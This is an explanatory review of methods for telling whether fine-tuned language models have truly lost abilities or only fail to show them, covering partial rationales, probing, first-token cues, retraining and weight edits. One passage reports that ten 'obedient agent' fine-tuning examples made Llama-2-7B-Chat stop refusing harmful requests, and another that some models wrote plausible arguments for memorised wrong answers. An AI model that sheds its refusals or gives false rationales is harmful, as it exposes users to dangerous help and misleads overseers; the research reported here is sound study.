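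In *PS-PPO*, Hwang and Kim (2026) measured how much of a model's own solution is enough to settle whether it will succeed, which we can call prefix sufficiency. They sampled 32 continuations from successive points in solutions by a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The success rate often levelled off well before the end of the solution. Early choices, such as how to divide up a problem, seem to decide much of the outcome. If so, the opening of a correct rationale helps a model more than its length suggests, because it already makes some of those choices correctly.

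Sun and colleagues could test directly whether it matters who wrote the rationales by measuring the recovery curve twice, once with the reference rationales and once with those each model wrote before it forgot the task. If the openings of a model's own rationales restored far more accuracy at the same k, without revealing more about the answers, some of its failures with the reference rationales would be false negatives. The difference may be small here, because the models had learned to write rationales in the style of the references.

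Training can also change how well a model uses a prefix without changing its ability much. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct solutions from different teachers. The models that learned from AM-Thinking-32B recovered from distraction less well than the others, although they did about as well on ordinary mathematics. Reinforcement learning then raised their recoverability by 15.3 to 28.9 points, their guidability by 8.3 to 8.7 points and their ordinary accuracy by 5.4 to 7.6 points. Training on the later tasks in the forgetting experiment could also have made the model better or worse at using a prefix. Part of the recovery curve would then reflect that change and not how much of the old skill remains.

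### Three recovery curves

A fair comparison needs recovery curves for three models: the model before forgetting, the same model after forgetting, and a model never trained on the task. Sun and colleagues compare the curve after forgetting with a single number, the model's accuracy before forgetting with no prefix. A curve for the never-trained model would measure what the prefix achieves without that training, replacing the earlier rough calculation for a model without the ability. A curve for the model before forgetting would show how an intact model performs with the same help, including any harm from a foreign prefix.

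If the skill is gone, the forgotten model should do no better than the never-trained one at any k. If only the instruction fails, its curve should join the one from before forgetting as soon as the prefix is long enough to show what the task is. These made-up accuracies for MNLI illustrate the two cases:

| k | Before forgetting | Never trained | After forgetting, skill gone | After forgetting, only the instruction fails |
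|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 36% | 36% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 40% | 40% | 81% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 58% | 58% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 86% | 86% | 90% |

At k = 0.6, the forgotten model again scores above its original 80% in both cases. By Sun and colleagues' standard, either would be a full recovery, even though the skill is gone in one of them. At k = 0.2, the scores in the two cases differ by 41 points.

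Real results would probably fall in between. The share of the training benefit that remains available at a given k is:

R(k) = (A_after(k) − A_never(k)) ÷ (A_before(k) − A_never(k))

If the forgotten model scored 62% at k = 0.2, R would be (62 − 40) ÷ (81 − 40), or about 0.54, so roughly half of the benefit would remain. At k = 0.6, the denominator is four points, only slightly more than chance could produce, so R would be almost meaningless.

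A copy of Llama2-13B that goes through the same sequence of tasks with MNLI left out is a better never-trained control than the original model with no fine-tuning. The original would be a poor control because it has not learned the format of the replies or the style of the rationales. It might do badly for those reasons and make the model that forgot MNLI look as if it had kept more than it did. The copy would learn the same format, and the later training should have similar side effects on its use of prefixes.

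A control that skips only MNLI isolates what the model gained from that task, but the other sentence-inference tasks in the sequence may teach much of the same skill. If this control recovered as well as the model that forgot MNLI, both models might have kept the skill from those other tasks. A second control that skips every sentence-inference task would test this. If its recovery curve were much lower, the shared recovery would come from training on sentence inference in general and not from the prefix.

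Neither control can remove what the models learned about comparing sentences in pretraining. If that knowledge were enough for high accuracy at k = 0.1, the never-trained curve would lie close to the curve from before forgetting, and an experimenter could not use MNLI to tell whether anything was lost. An invented task, such as labelling strings of letters by an arbitrary rule, would avoid this problem. The experimenter could train one copy of the model on the rule but not another, then give both the same later tasks. The second copy could not already know the rule, so any success it had with a partial rationale would come from the prefix, guessing, or working out the rule from the prefix.

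## How does the test compare with asking for the answer directly?

Direct-answer probing avoids leakage from a rationale by leaving the rationale out. The experimenter judges what a model knows from the answer it gives, or from the probability it assigns to an answer, without supplying any reasoning or having the model write any. The experimenter can ask a plain question, offer a choice of answers, compare the probabilities of different answers, sample many answers, or train a classifier to score candidate answers from the model's internal states. Most of these methods give the model less help than a partial rationale does, so their successes are easier to interpret. But a model may know something that a direct question doesn't bring out, which makes failures harder to interpret.

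### One question, one answer

If an answer is hard to guess, a model that gives it in reply to a plain question very probably knows it. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence of ignorance. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) started with factual questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then insisted on a particular false answer until the model accepted it, and the researchers asked the question again with different versions of the earlier conversation in the context. With the same weights, Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases when the context contained the whole conversation, and in 42 of 46 when it contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models in this comparison, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

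Multiple choice tests recognition rather than recall. A model that can't produce a name may still pick it from a list, but with four options it can also guess right a quarter of the time. MNLI questions are already multiple choice because the instruction lists the three labels, yet a model can still give an answer outside the list, such as "Health and Wellness". An experimenter can prevent this by comparing only the probabilities that the model assigns to the three labels and taking the highest. Adding this test to the recovery curve at k = 0 would take little extra work. If a forgotten model chose the right label far more than a third of the time, it could evidently still compare sentences without the help of a rationale. A low score would be only weak evidence that it had lost this ability, because these models learned to write a rationale before the label and may need those steps to reach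 it.

### Scoring many answers

A model's single reply depends on how the question is worded and how the tokens are sampled. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge of a fact by how well the model ranks a whole set of candidate answers:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one) ÷ (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

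If K = 1, every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one. K depends on how one scores the candidates. One possible score is the probability that the model would write the answer, either as it stands or adjusted for length. Another is the probability the model gives to "True" when shown an answer and asked whether it is correct. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the hidden states, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a question and an answer.

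In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. With two correct and four incorrect candidates, there are eight pairs to rank:

| Scoring method | Top candidate | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| Probability adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
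| Probability of "True" | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5 of 8 |
| Classifier on hidden states | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The full study covered three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was not among them. The classifier ranked the answers better than any other method for every model and every kind of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best other method, but the gap ranged from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for the Gemma model. Gekhman and colleagues call this gap "hidden knowledge".

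For 9% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right, yet the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. Repeated sampling would miss this knowledge. The classifier is unlikely to have learned only to recognise answers the model was likely to give. Its correct training examples were answers the model had given as its first choice, so a classifier that had learned only this would have ranked a never-sampled answer low.

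The classifier must be given the correct answer as a candidate, so it measures recognition. It also learns from about 2,000 labelled questions, which could teach it something the model doesn't know. This risk is small for facts, because learning who wrote one book doesn't help with another, and the researchers kept the test facts out of the training data. It is much greater for a skill, because a classifier trained on MNLI labels might learn to compare sentences itself, using general information about language in the hidden states. Running the same procedure on a never-trained control would show how much the classifier had learned this way.

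Repeated sampling has a different weakness. It is usually scored by pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds (here k is the number of attempts, not the prefix fraction). Lucky guesses add little to this score when the answer is one of thousands of names. But MNLI has only three labels, so repeated guessing soon succeeds, as it could in the search for strings. Pass@k is therefore useless for MNLI, although the share of successful attempts would still be informative.

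### Completing a text instead of following an instruction

If later training has weakened a model's response to instructions, an experimenter can test its knowledge without giving it instructions. *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses two question formats. In the completion format, the model receives "The capital city of Japan is" and should continue with "Tokyo". In the instruction format, it also receives a numbered list of cities and must give the number next to Tokyo.

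Researchers trained Llama2-7B-Chat on six tasks in sequence, including code generation and meeting summaries, and tested it on four general benchmarks. By the end, average accuracy had fallen by 10.24 points in the instruction format but risen by 1.93 points in the completion format. They concluded that the model had kept its knowledge but lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

Sun and colleagues object that the conclusion is less persuasive because the training used instructions while the test of knowledge used completion. The objection is fair for skills, since continuing a sentence about Japan and choosing from a numbered list require different abilities, and a model can keep one and lose the other. The completion result is better evidence that the facts survived. In both formats, Jiang and colleagues took the listed answer with the highest probability, so the ten-point fall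 came from the model choosing wrong options, not from answers outside the list.

Their second experiment partly answers the objection, because it stays within the instruction format. They looked for a pattern of internal activity that makes the model carry out a given instruction, which they call an instruction vector. Its parts come from attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer:

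1. Give the model prompts with worked examples of the task, record the output of each head at the last token, and average it over the prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the model usually fails. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. Take the ten heads with the largest rise, averaged over several tasks, and add up their average outputs.

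CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge with five options per question. Inserting such activity into a model that saw no worked examples raised its accuracy on this test from 24% to 68%. Removing it from a model that performed well reduced accuracy from 52% to 0%. Jiang and colleagues report that adding the vector after later training restored performance. They infer that fine-tuning mostly adds new patterns of processing that overshadow the old ones.

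The experiment uses one vector for every question in a task, so the vector can't contain the individual answers. Sun and colleagues fitted their strings to single questions, so those strings could contain the answers. The vector may convey what the task is and which answers are allowed, but that information alone would give a score of only about 20% on CommonsenseQA. The experiment is therefore good evidence that abilities can survive without being triggered. However, it covers one model and mostly tests abilities from before the fine-tuning, whereas the skills in the partial-rationale experiment came from the fine-tuning.

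### Stored or recallable

Calderon and colleagues measured missing knowledge and failed recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They wrote ten questions about each fact and collected eight answers to every question from each of 13 models. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct.

Two of the ten questions test whether the model has encoded a fact. In one, the model reads the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer would appear, 116 words on average, and completes the sentence. In the other, the same text ends with a question. The model counts as having encoded the fact if it passes either one, because the text closely resembles what it probably saw in pretraining. To count as knowing the fact, the model has to pass four other questions without the source text. Two of these are in the original direction and two are in reverse, as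 in the example of Oasis and the Boardwalk. The remaining four questions are multiple choice.

The researchers asked the knowledge questions with and without thinking, their term for reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
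| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. These frontier models failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts without thinking and 11% to 12% with thinking. In small models, missing knowledge was a larger problem than failed recall. The share of facts that Google's Gemma 3 models had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

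The definitions create part of the gap between encoding and recall. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two questions, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. If it passed each question independently 90% of the time, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%. Real results on related questions are far from independent, so the built-in gap must be smaller. But GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its encoded facts on questions in the original direction and 74% on reverse questions, so much of the problem remains when each direction is considered separately.

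The Wikipedia text could also leak clues, as a rationale can. Calderon and colleagues chose answers that a model should not be able to guess from the text, and the smallest model completed only 15% of the facts after reading it. This is a rough check, since a larger model might infer more from the same text.

The multiple-choice results support the view that the models had stored more than they could recall. On open questions, 12 of the 13 models did worse in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, nine did better in reverse and the other four did about equally well in both directions, so the models could recognise reverse connections that they had trouble producing.

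### Why the encoding test excludes thinking

A model can work out a fact it never stored. It might recall that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a small club there, and make an educated guess. If the model could think during the encoding test, this guess would count as a stored fact. Calderon and colleagues therefore measure encoding without letting the model think, and allow thinking only to see whether it helps with recall.

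In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with 5% to 20% of those that were not encoded. This large difference suggests that thinking mainly helps a model reach stored facts. The 5% to 20% may include both facts the model inferred and stored facts that the encoding test missed.

Preventing a model from reasoning makes sense when testing for facts but not for procedures. When a model compares two sentences, the test measures its ability to infer, and preventing it from reasoning could make an intact skill look lost. The partial-rationale test has to let the model reason, so the experimenter needs another way to tell whether the model kept the skill or worked it out with the help of the prefix.

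In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning helps a model recall facts by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so part of the benefit came from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Extra computation could also explain part of a recovery curve. The effect may be absent in Llama2, since earlier studies found no benefit from filler in older models, but a prefix of meaningless text as long as the partial reasoning would be an easy control.

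The content of the reasoning also mattered. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed statements that gave the answer, and supplied the rest. The model did much better with these facts than with filler of similar length. In one case, it failed to name the tenth king of Nepal until the prompt listed the first nine. This is close to a partial-rationale test for facts, with the advantage that it adds no outside knowledge, because the facts come from the model's own reasoning. But the filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list.

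A wrong answer after thinking doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge either. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that models trained to reason do not by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. Asking them to think step by step still helped with factual questions, although they don't need to be asked for mathematics or programming. Gekhman and colleagues also found that, on the harder question set, reasoning led to a correct answer 26.4% of the time when it contained at least one false statement, compared with 41.4% when all its statements were true.

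A model can write out its reasoning and then give a correct answer that did not come from that reasoning. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to associate questions with wrong answers, and separately added misleading hints to the models' reasoning. Both changes altered final answers, and some models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers they had memorised. Answers in mathematics and logic were less affected than those in other fields, which suggests that the models relied more on reasoning there. For a factual question, it hardly matters whether the model remembered the answer before or after it wrote the rationale, since it knew the fact either way, but the difference is important when testing a procedure, because a model can remember an answer without being able to carry out the steps. New test questions, such as those in the forgetting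 experiment, make it less likely that the model has memorised the answers.

### Supplying the start of the answer

First-token cueing, the method of Sok and colleagues, lies between a plain question and a partial rationale because it supplies the first token of the correct answer but no reasoning. The cue corrected 40% to 49% of the errors on answers longer than one token in 13 of the 16 models, including the largest. It also made some correct answers wrong, from 4% of them in the best case to 37% in the smallest model.

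Sok and colleagues also tried prefixes other than the correct token and a random one. In two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points. A generic opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed accuracy by less than a point in the smaller of the two. Giving the correct token helped most when the model had nearly chosen it by itself. It corrected 65.5% of the errors when the token was among the model's second to fifth choices, and 30.3% when it ranked below the thousandth.

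The researchers then compared the cue with reasoning that the models wrote without help. They sampled 16 chains of thought per question from Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. For the 8B model, at least one of the 16 reached the right answer on 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. The two methods thus tend to correct the same errors, even though only the cue supplies part of the answer.

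Sok and colleagues treat success in any of the 16 attempts as a sign that the model has encoded the fact, and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues deliberately excluded thinking from their encoding test and required at least five of eight answers to be correct. One success in 16 may come from inference or luck. The overlap shows that the models can reach many of these answers without a cue, but not that they had stored them.

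### The crossed-cue control

A correct first token is still part of the answer, and a model might use it to guess. To separate knowledge from guessing, Sok and colleagues compared correct and incorrect starts that were equally informative. Suppose one question asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics (Paris) and another which city hosted the 1908 Olympics (London). The control works like this:

1. Keep only questions for which the correct first token is missing from the model's likely starts, the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The model was unlikely to begin with "P" for the 1900 question or "L" for the 1908 one.
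2. Pair questions whose answers are of the same type, here two cities, and check that neither start could begin a correct answer to the other question. Choose pairs in which the model gives the two starts similar probabilities. The main results include only questions for which these differ by a factor of at most about 2.7.
3. Give each question both starts. The model continues "P" and "L" after the 1900 question, and again after the 1908 question.
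4. Measure how confident each continuation is by its average entropy, which is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens.
5. Count how often the model continues the correct start more confidently than the incorrect one.

If the model used the letters only as clues, it should continue "P" and "L" with equal confidence after the 1900 question, since each leads to a plausible city. The correct start would then get the more confident continuation about half the time. Pairing both letters with both questions also cancels any effect of the letters themselves. If "P" always led to confident continuations, this would favour the correct start in the 1900 question and the incorrect start in the 1908 question.

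| Model | Questions | Answer changed after the correct start | Answer changed after the incorrect start | Correct start continued more confidently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2,332 | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,485 | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 2,845 | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 1,760 | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

The models changed their answers about as often after a wrong start as after a right one, so a changed answer isn't evidence of knowledge. Their confidence is, because every model's confidence favoured the correct start in 60% to 67% of the questions, far more than chance could explain with so many questions. If we assume that a model either recognises the correct start or picks at random, the models recognised it in a fifth to a third of the questions.

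The preference may partly reflect general associations. A French name in the question could make any French answer more plausible, even if the model doesn't know the particular fact. Matching the probabilities of the first tokens doesn't make the complete answers equally plausible. When the researchers matched answer types more strictly, for example by pairing cities with cities instead of any two places, Llama-3.1 8B still showed a clear preference. It was the only model they tested this way.

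Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B try a start for each of the 26 letters and ten digits, then choose the complete answer to which it assigned the highest probability. Accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.2%, although a correct answer was among the 36 candidates for 64.2% of the questions. When the model passed over a correct candidate, it usually chose the same wrong start it would have chosen anyway.

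### A crossed control for rationales

Swapping rationales between questions would not work, because reasoning about a northerner's hat makes no sense after a question about a doctor. But MNLI has only three labels, so an experimenter could use the same two openings for every question, such as: "If the first text is true, the second must be true as well, because" and "If the first text is true, the second cannot be true, because". Each opening effectively states a label, which would ruin an ordinary partial-rationale test but does no harm here, because the model receives both openings for every question and nothing indicates which is correct.

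The experimenter would take equal numbers of "entailment" and "contradiction" questions and keep those for which the forgotten model assigns about equal probability to the two openings. The model would continue both openings, and the experimenter would compare the confidence of the reasons it gives, leaving out the final label. A model that always writes more confidently after "cannot be true" would favour the correct opening in exactly half of the questions, so a model would have to use the two sentences to do better.

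Running the same comparison on the model before it forgot the task and on a never-trained control would give two scores to judge the result against. Suppose the model favoured the correct opening in 82% of questions before forgetting, and the control does so in 55%. If the model now scores 78%, it can still tell the labels apart almost as well as before. If it scores 56%, the experiment provides no evidence that the model retained anything it learned from MNLI.

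This version could fail if models argue equally fluently for either label. The invented justifications that Wang and colleagues observed suggest that they might. The problem would be visible in the score before forgetting, which would be close to 50% even though the model could do the task. A version closer to the original test would use the first fifth of two rationales for each question, one for the right label and one for a wrong label. This would test the model on real reasoning, but it would be harder to match the two openings, which should have the same length and similar probability.

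### Comparing the methods

| Method | Supplied besides the question | What can leak | What a success shows | What a failure shows | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | nothing | almost nothing | the model can produce the answer, if it is hard to guess | this wording and context did not bring the answer out | facts and procedures |
| Multiple choice | possible answers | the right answer is on the list | recognition, if accuracy is well above guessing | the model cannot recognise the answer in this format | facts, and procedures with fixed labels |
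| Probability of the answer | candidate answers | the right answer is among the candidates | the model favours the right answer over the others | the answer is unlikely in this format, but the model may still know it | facts, and procedures with fixed labels |
| Repeated sampling | nothing, but many attempts | lucky guesses | the model can reach the answer | the model almost never writes the answer, but may still recognise it | facts, and procedures with many possible answers |
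| Classifier on hidden states | candidate answers; labelled examples to train the classifier | what the classifier learns from its training | the hidden states distinguish right from wrong answers | this classifier could not find the information | facts |
| Text completion | the start of a sentence or the source text | clues in the text | the model has probably stored the fact | the fact is missing, or the text did not bring it out | facts |
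| Instruction vector | averaged activity from worked examples | the task and the allowed answers | the ability is present but the instruction does not trigger it | the ability is lost, or the vector is a poor one | procedures |
| First-token cueing | the start of the answer | part of the answer | the model can finish the answer; with crossed cues, that it recognises the right start | the fact is missing, or one token was not enough | facts |
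| Partial rationale | the start of correct reasoning | the task, the labels, evidence and sometimes the answer | the model can finish this reasoning; survival of the ability only if it beats a never-trained control | the ability is lost, or the model cannot continue this reasoning | procedures |

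## What do retraining and changes to the weights show about lost abilities?

Further training or a small edit to the weights can bring back an ability that a model seems to have lost. Neither method gives the model a rationale that could leak the answer. But the training might teach the ability again, or the edit might copy it back from an older version of the model. The clearest experiments use invented facts, because the researchers then know exactly what the model learned and when.

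### Inferring the wrong task

Kotha and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning biases a model towards inferring that it faces a recent task. If so, a model could keep an ability without showing it. Suppose a model treats 90% of sentence-inference questions as sentence inference before it trains on topics, and 20% afterwards. If it compares the sentences in those cases and is right 85% of the time, but is always wrong in the others, its accuracy drops from about 77% to 17%, although it compares sentences as well as before.

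If this is right, a prompt that leads the model to infer the correct task should restore its accuracy. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* cites work by Kotha and colleagues as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. Changing the prompt supplies no reasoning, and if the change is the same for every question, it can't contain the individual answers. But we learn little if a prompt fails, because another might have worked.

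### Invented biographies

Zheng et al. used retraining instead. They invented 200,000 people and gave each a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people, then on questions about people from that group. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its earlier training.

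Accuracy on the earlier questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of this last stage. The model had taken 80,000 steps to learn the facts, so the researchers doubted it could have lost them so quickly. They took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each copy for one pass on half of the earlier questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of the stage scored 96%.

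The retraining can't have taught the model the answers it was tested on. The researchers assigned birth cities, universities and employers at random, so the model couldn't work out one person's answers from another's. With 200 possible birth cities and 300 universities, guessing would rarely succeed either. Retraining on half of the MNLI questions would be much weaker evidence, because the model could learn from those questions how to compare sentences in general.

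Zheng et al. count knowledge as retained if further training on data that shares no knowledge with the old task can restore the old performance. Only some such training has to work, so one failed attempt cannot prove that the knowledge is gone. They call a large fall in performance despite retained knowledge "spurious forgetting".

Half of the old questions is a lot of retraining data, and a separate experiment used far less. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request in a safety test. After researchers trained it on ten examples that gave it the identity of an obedient agent, it refused none. Training it on ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the ability survived than the biographies provide, because the test counts only refusals of harmful requests. A model that had just learned to refuse everything would also score well, and ten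 examples repeated ten times might be enough to teach that.

In the biography experiment, the early training steps especially disturbed the layers nearest the input. Freezing some of those layers while the model learned about the new people raised its final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%. Even without either protection, retraining could bring back the model's answers to 96% of the old questions.

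*Spurious forgetting* might also explain why a short prefix helps. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that a model's alignment with a task is only a few tokens deep. If later training damages only the start of the reply, supplying the first few words should skip the damaged part and restore full accuracy. But Llama2-13B needed 40% of the rationale to recover steadily on MNLI, so damage to the first few words can't be the whole explanation in that case.

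### Old facts that return without practice

Palit and colleagues found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that old facts can come back while a model trains only on new ones. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on facts about two groups of 2,000 invented people until the networks recalled every fact. They randomly split the possible answers to each question between the groups, so people in group A might come from Boston or Chicago, and people in group B from Denver or Miami.

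The networks were then trained on facts about 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half. In a standard transformer, recall of group A's facts fell to 53% after 30 steps, climbed back to 93%, and later sank to 75%. The researchers call these phases collapse, recovery and erosion. This training included nothing about group A, so the facts that returned must have survived the collapse. When the new answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly, to 94% after 1,000 steps.

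When its performance was lowest, the network still ranked the right answer above all other answers from group A's half for 97% of the facts. It answered wrongly because answers from the other half now scored higher, so it might output "Denver" when the right answer was "Boston".

*SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, treats a wrong answer in the right format as a sign of true loss, and an answer in the wrong format as superficial forgetting. "Denver" is the right kind of answer to a question about a hometown, so this rule would count it as true loss when it is wrong. The collapse shows that the rule is unreliable. For the same reason, a model that answers "yes" instead of "no" to an MNLI question may still be able to compare sentences.

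### How a shared shift hides facts

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network, an associative memory. It stores each fact as a key, which stands for the question, and a value, which is the answer. The key for fact i is:

kᵢ = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × eᵢ

Here μ is a direction that all keys share, eᵢ is a random direction specific to fact i, and α sets how much of the key is shared. Questions about two people's hometowns, for example, would have similar keys because they differ only in the name. The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state, rescales the hidden state to a fixed length (normalisation, which transformers also do), and uses the result to score the possible answers.

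Learning a new fact changes the weight matrix, which moves the hidden state of every fact with a similar key. For an old fact, the movement is roughly:

rate of change of the hidden state ≈ −α × (average error on the new facts)

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so their hidden states all move together. If the new answers all come from one half, the errors push in the same direction. This common shift then raises the scores of the answers in that half for the old questions too, which hides group A's facts.

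The shift also happens faster than the network learns individual facts. The average error affects every hidden state with weight α, while the error on one new fact affects its own hidden state with weight 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. With α = 0.5 and 128 new facts, the weights are 1/2 and 1/128, so the average error has 64 times the weight. The collapse therefore comes before the network has learned most of the new answers.

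Normalisation later reverses the shift. Suppose a hidden state has a shared part of length s and an individual part of length r at right angles to it. After normalisation, the individual part has this share of the total length:

r ÷ √(s² + r²)

If r = 3 and the shift grows from s = 0 to s = 4, the share falls from 1 to 0.6. At first, this helps the network learn, because the individual parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers, and shrinking them reduces the error. Once those parts point to the right answers, the large shift hinders learning.

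In the researchers' equation, the shift grows when r × γ_shared − s × γ_individual is positive and shrinks when it is negative. Each γ measures how strongly one part of the hidden state favours the right answers to the new facts over the network's current predictions. Early in training, γ_individual is negative, so the shift grows. Later, γ_shared is close to zero and γ_individual is positive, so training shrinks the shift for both old and new facts. When the researchers removed normalisation, the network never recovered group A's facts.

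Erosion, by contrast, happens because each new fact also moves the old hidden states by small amounts that differ from fact to fact, and nothing in training reverses these movements. In the simple network, removing the shared part of the weight change when recall was lowest raised it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, the same edit raised recall only to 91%, because some individual facts had eroded.

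### Removing one direction from the weights

A pretrained language model was not built to fit this theory, so it is a harder test of it. Palit and colleagues used OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and tracked 422 facts, 87% of which it initially recalled. They fine-tuned one copy on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, and another on real products whose manufacturers the model did not know. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

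Fine-tuning adds an update, ΔW, to each weight matrix. Any such update can be written as a sum of simple terms, from largest to smallest:

ΔW = c₁u₁v₁ᵀ + c₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a column of numbers (u) times a row of numbers (vᵀ), scaled by its size (c). If all the new facts push the weights in a common direction, most of that push should be in the first term. The researchers subtracted this term from the updates to 112 weight matrices and tested the edited model without training it further:

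| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled, before and after the edit | New facts recalled, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% → 77% | 3% → 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% → 70% | 90% → 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% → 88% | 46% → 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% → 79% | 100% → 66% |

Subtracting a random term of the same size left recall of the old facts unchanged.

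Recall of the old facts partly recovered during training when they concerned invented people, but for real products it kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. The researchers' explanation is that a car's name suggests a carmaker, so the common shift keeps helping the model choose among manufacturers and training never removes it. Yet the edit brought back most of the lost facts about products too, so a lasting fall in accuracy doesn't show that training has erased the knowledge.

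The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so it might simply have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check, the researchers compared the edited and unedited models when both recalled the same share of new facts (66% of the products' manufacturers). The edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and the unedited one 72%, so a return to an earlier stage does not by itself explain the result.

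Unlike the strings Sun and colleagues used, this edit is not fitted to particular questions. The researchers can compute it without any old answers, but they need the original weights. Subtracting the whole update would restore the original model, so it wouldn't show what had survived. Subtracting one term, which holds about 15% of a typical update by squared size, is more informative. The random control is a little too easy to beat, because a random term is hardly part of the update and subtracting it doesn't bring the model closer to the original. Subtracting several smaller terms of the update, with the same combined size as the one term, would be a fairer comparison.

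### Other repairs, and a warning

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) make nearly the opposite edit. They keep the largest terms of each update, which they believe carry the new task, and delete the many small ones as noise. For a square matrix, the cutoff is about 2.9 times the median term size. They fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each and tested them on nine other benchmarks.

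One of these models, Qwen3.5-4B, solved 93.0% of a set of school mathematics problems before it was trained on medical questions and 1.1% afterwards. The edit recovered 87.6% of that loss, raising the score to about 82%. Across the 30 cases in which a benchmark score had fallen by at least three points, the edit recovered an average of 81% of the loss. After the edit, the models kept 97% of their accuracy on the tasks they had been fine-tuned for.

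These results show that much of the damage can be separated from the new learning. They are weaker evidence that the abilities survived in the fine-tuned weights, because deleting a term restores the original values in that direction. Even if fine-tuning had erased part of an ability, the edit could put it back.

The two edits might still be compatible, because each could repair a different kind of damage. A large common shift could hide old knowledge while many small changes gradually erase it. Neither team tried both edits on the same model.

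A repair can also improve a model that has no hidden ability to recover. In *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, Yang (2026) compared 14 models with the base models they came from. He changed only the final token predictions, giving each token a fixed bonus or penalty and adjusting how evenly the model spread its probability over the tokens. This recovered up to 36% of the rise in loss on ordinary web text. But when he simulated random damage to a model, the same method recovered 29%. Recovering a third of the rise in loss is therefore weak evidence that an ability survived, unless a randomly damaged model recovers much less.

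### Pseudo-forgetting, then actual forgetting

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, tried to return fine-tuned models to their base version by training them on ordinary text. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B on a set of instructions and responses for ten epochs, or passes through the data. They then trained models from different epochs on about 40,000 web passages similar to the pretraining data. They chose passages that a Llama model could already predict well, so that this training would teach the models little new.

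After this restoration, the models predicted other web text about as well as the base models did. On two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, restored models from the early epochs of fine-tuning scored at least as well as the base model, but those from later epochs still scored lower. The change came after about four epochs for the 7B model and two for the 13B model.

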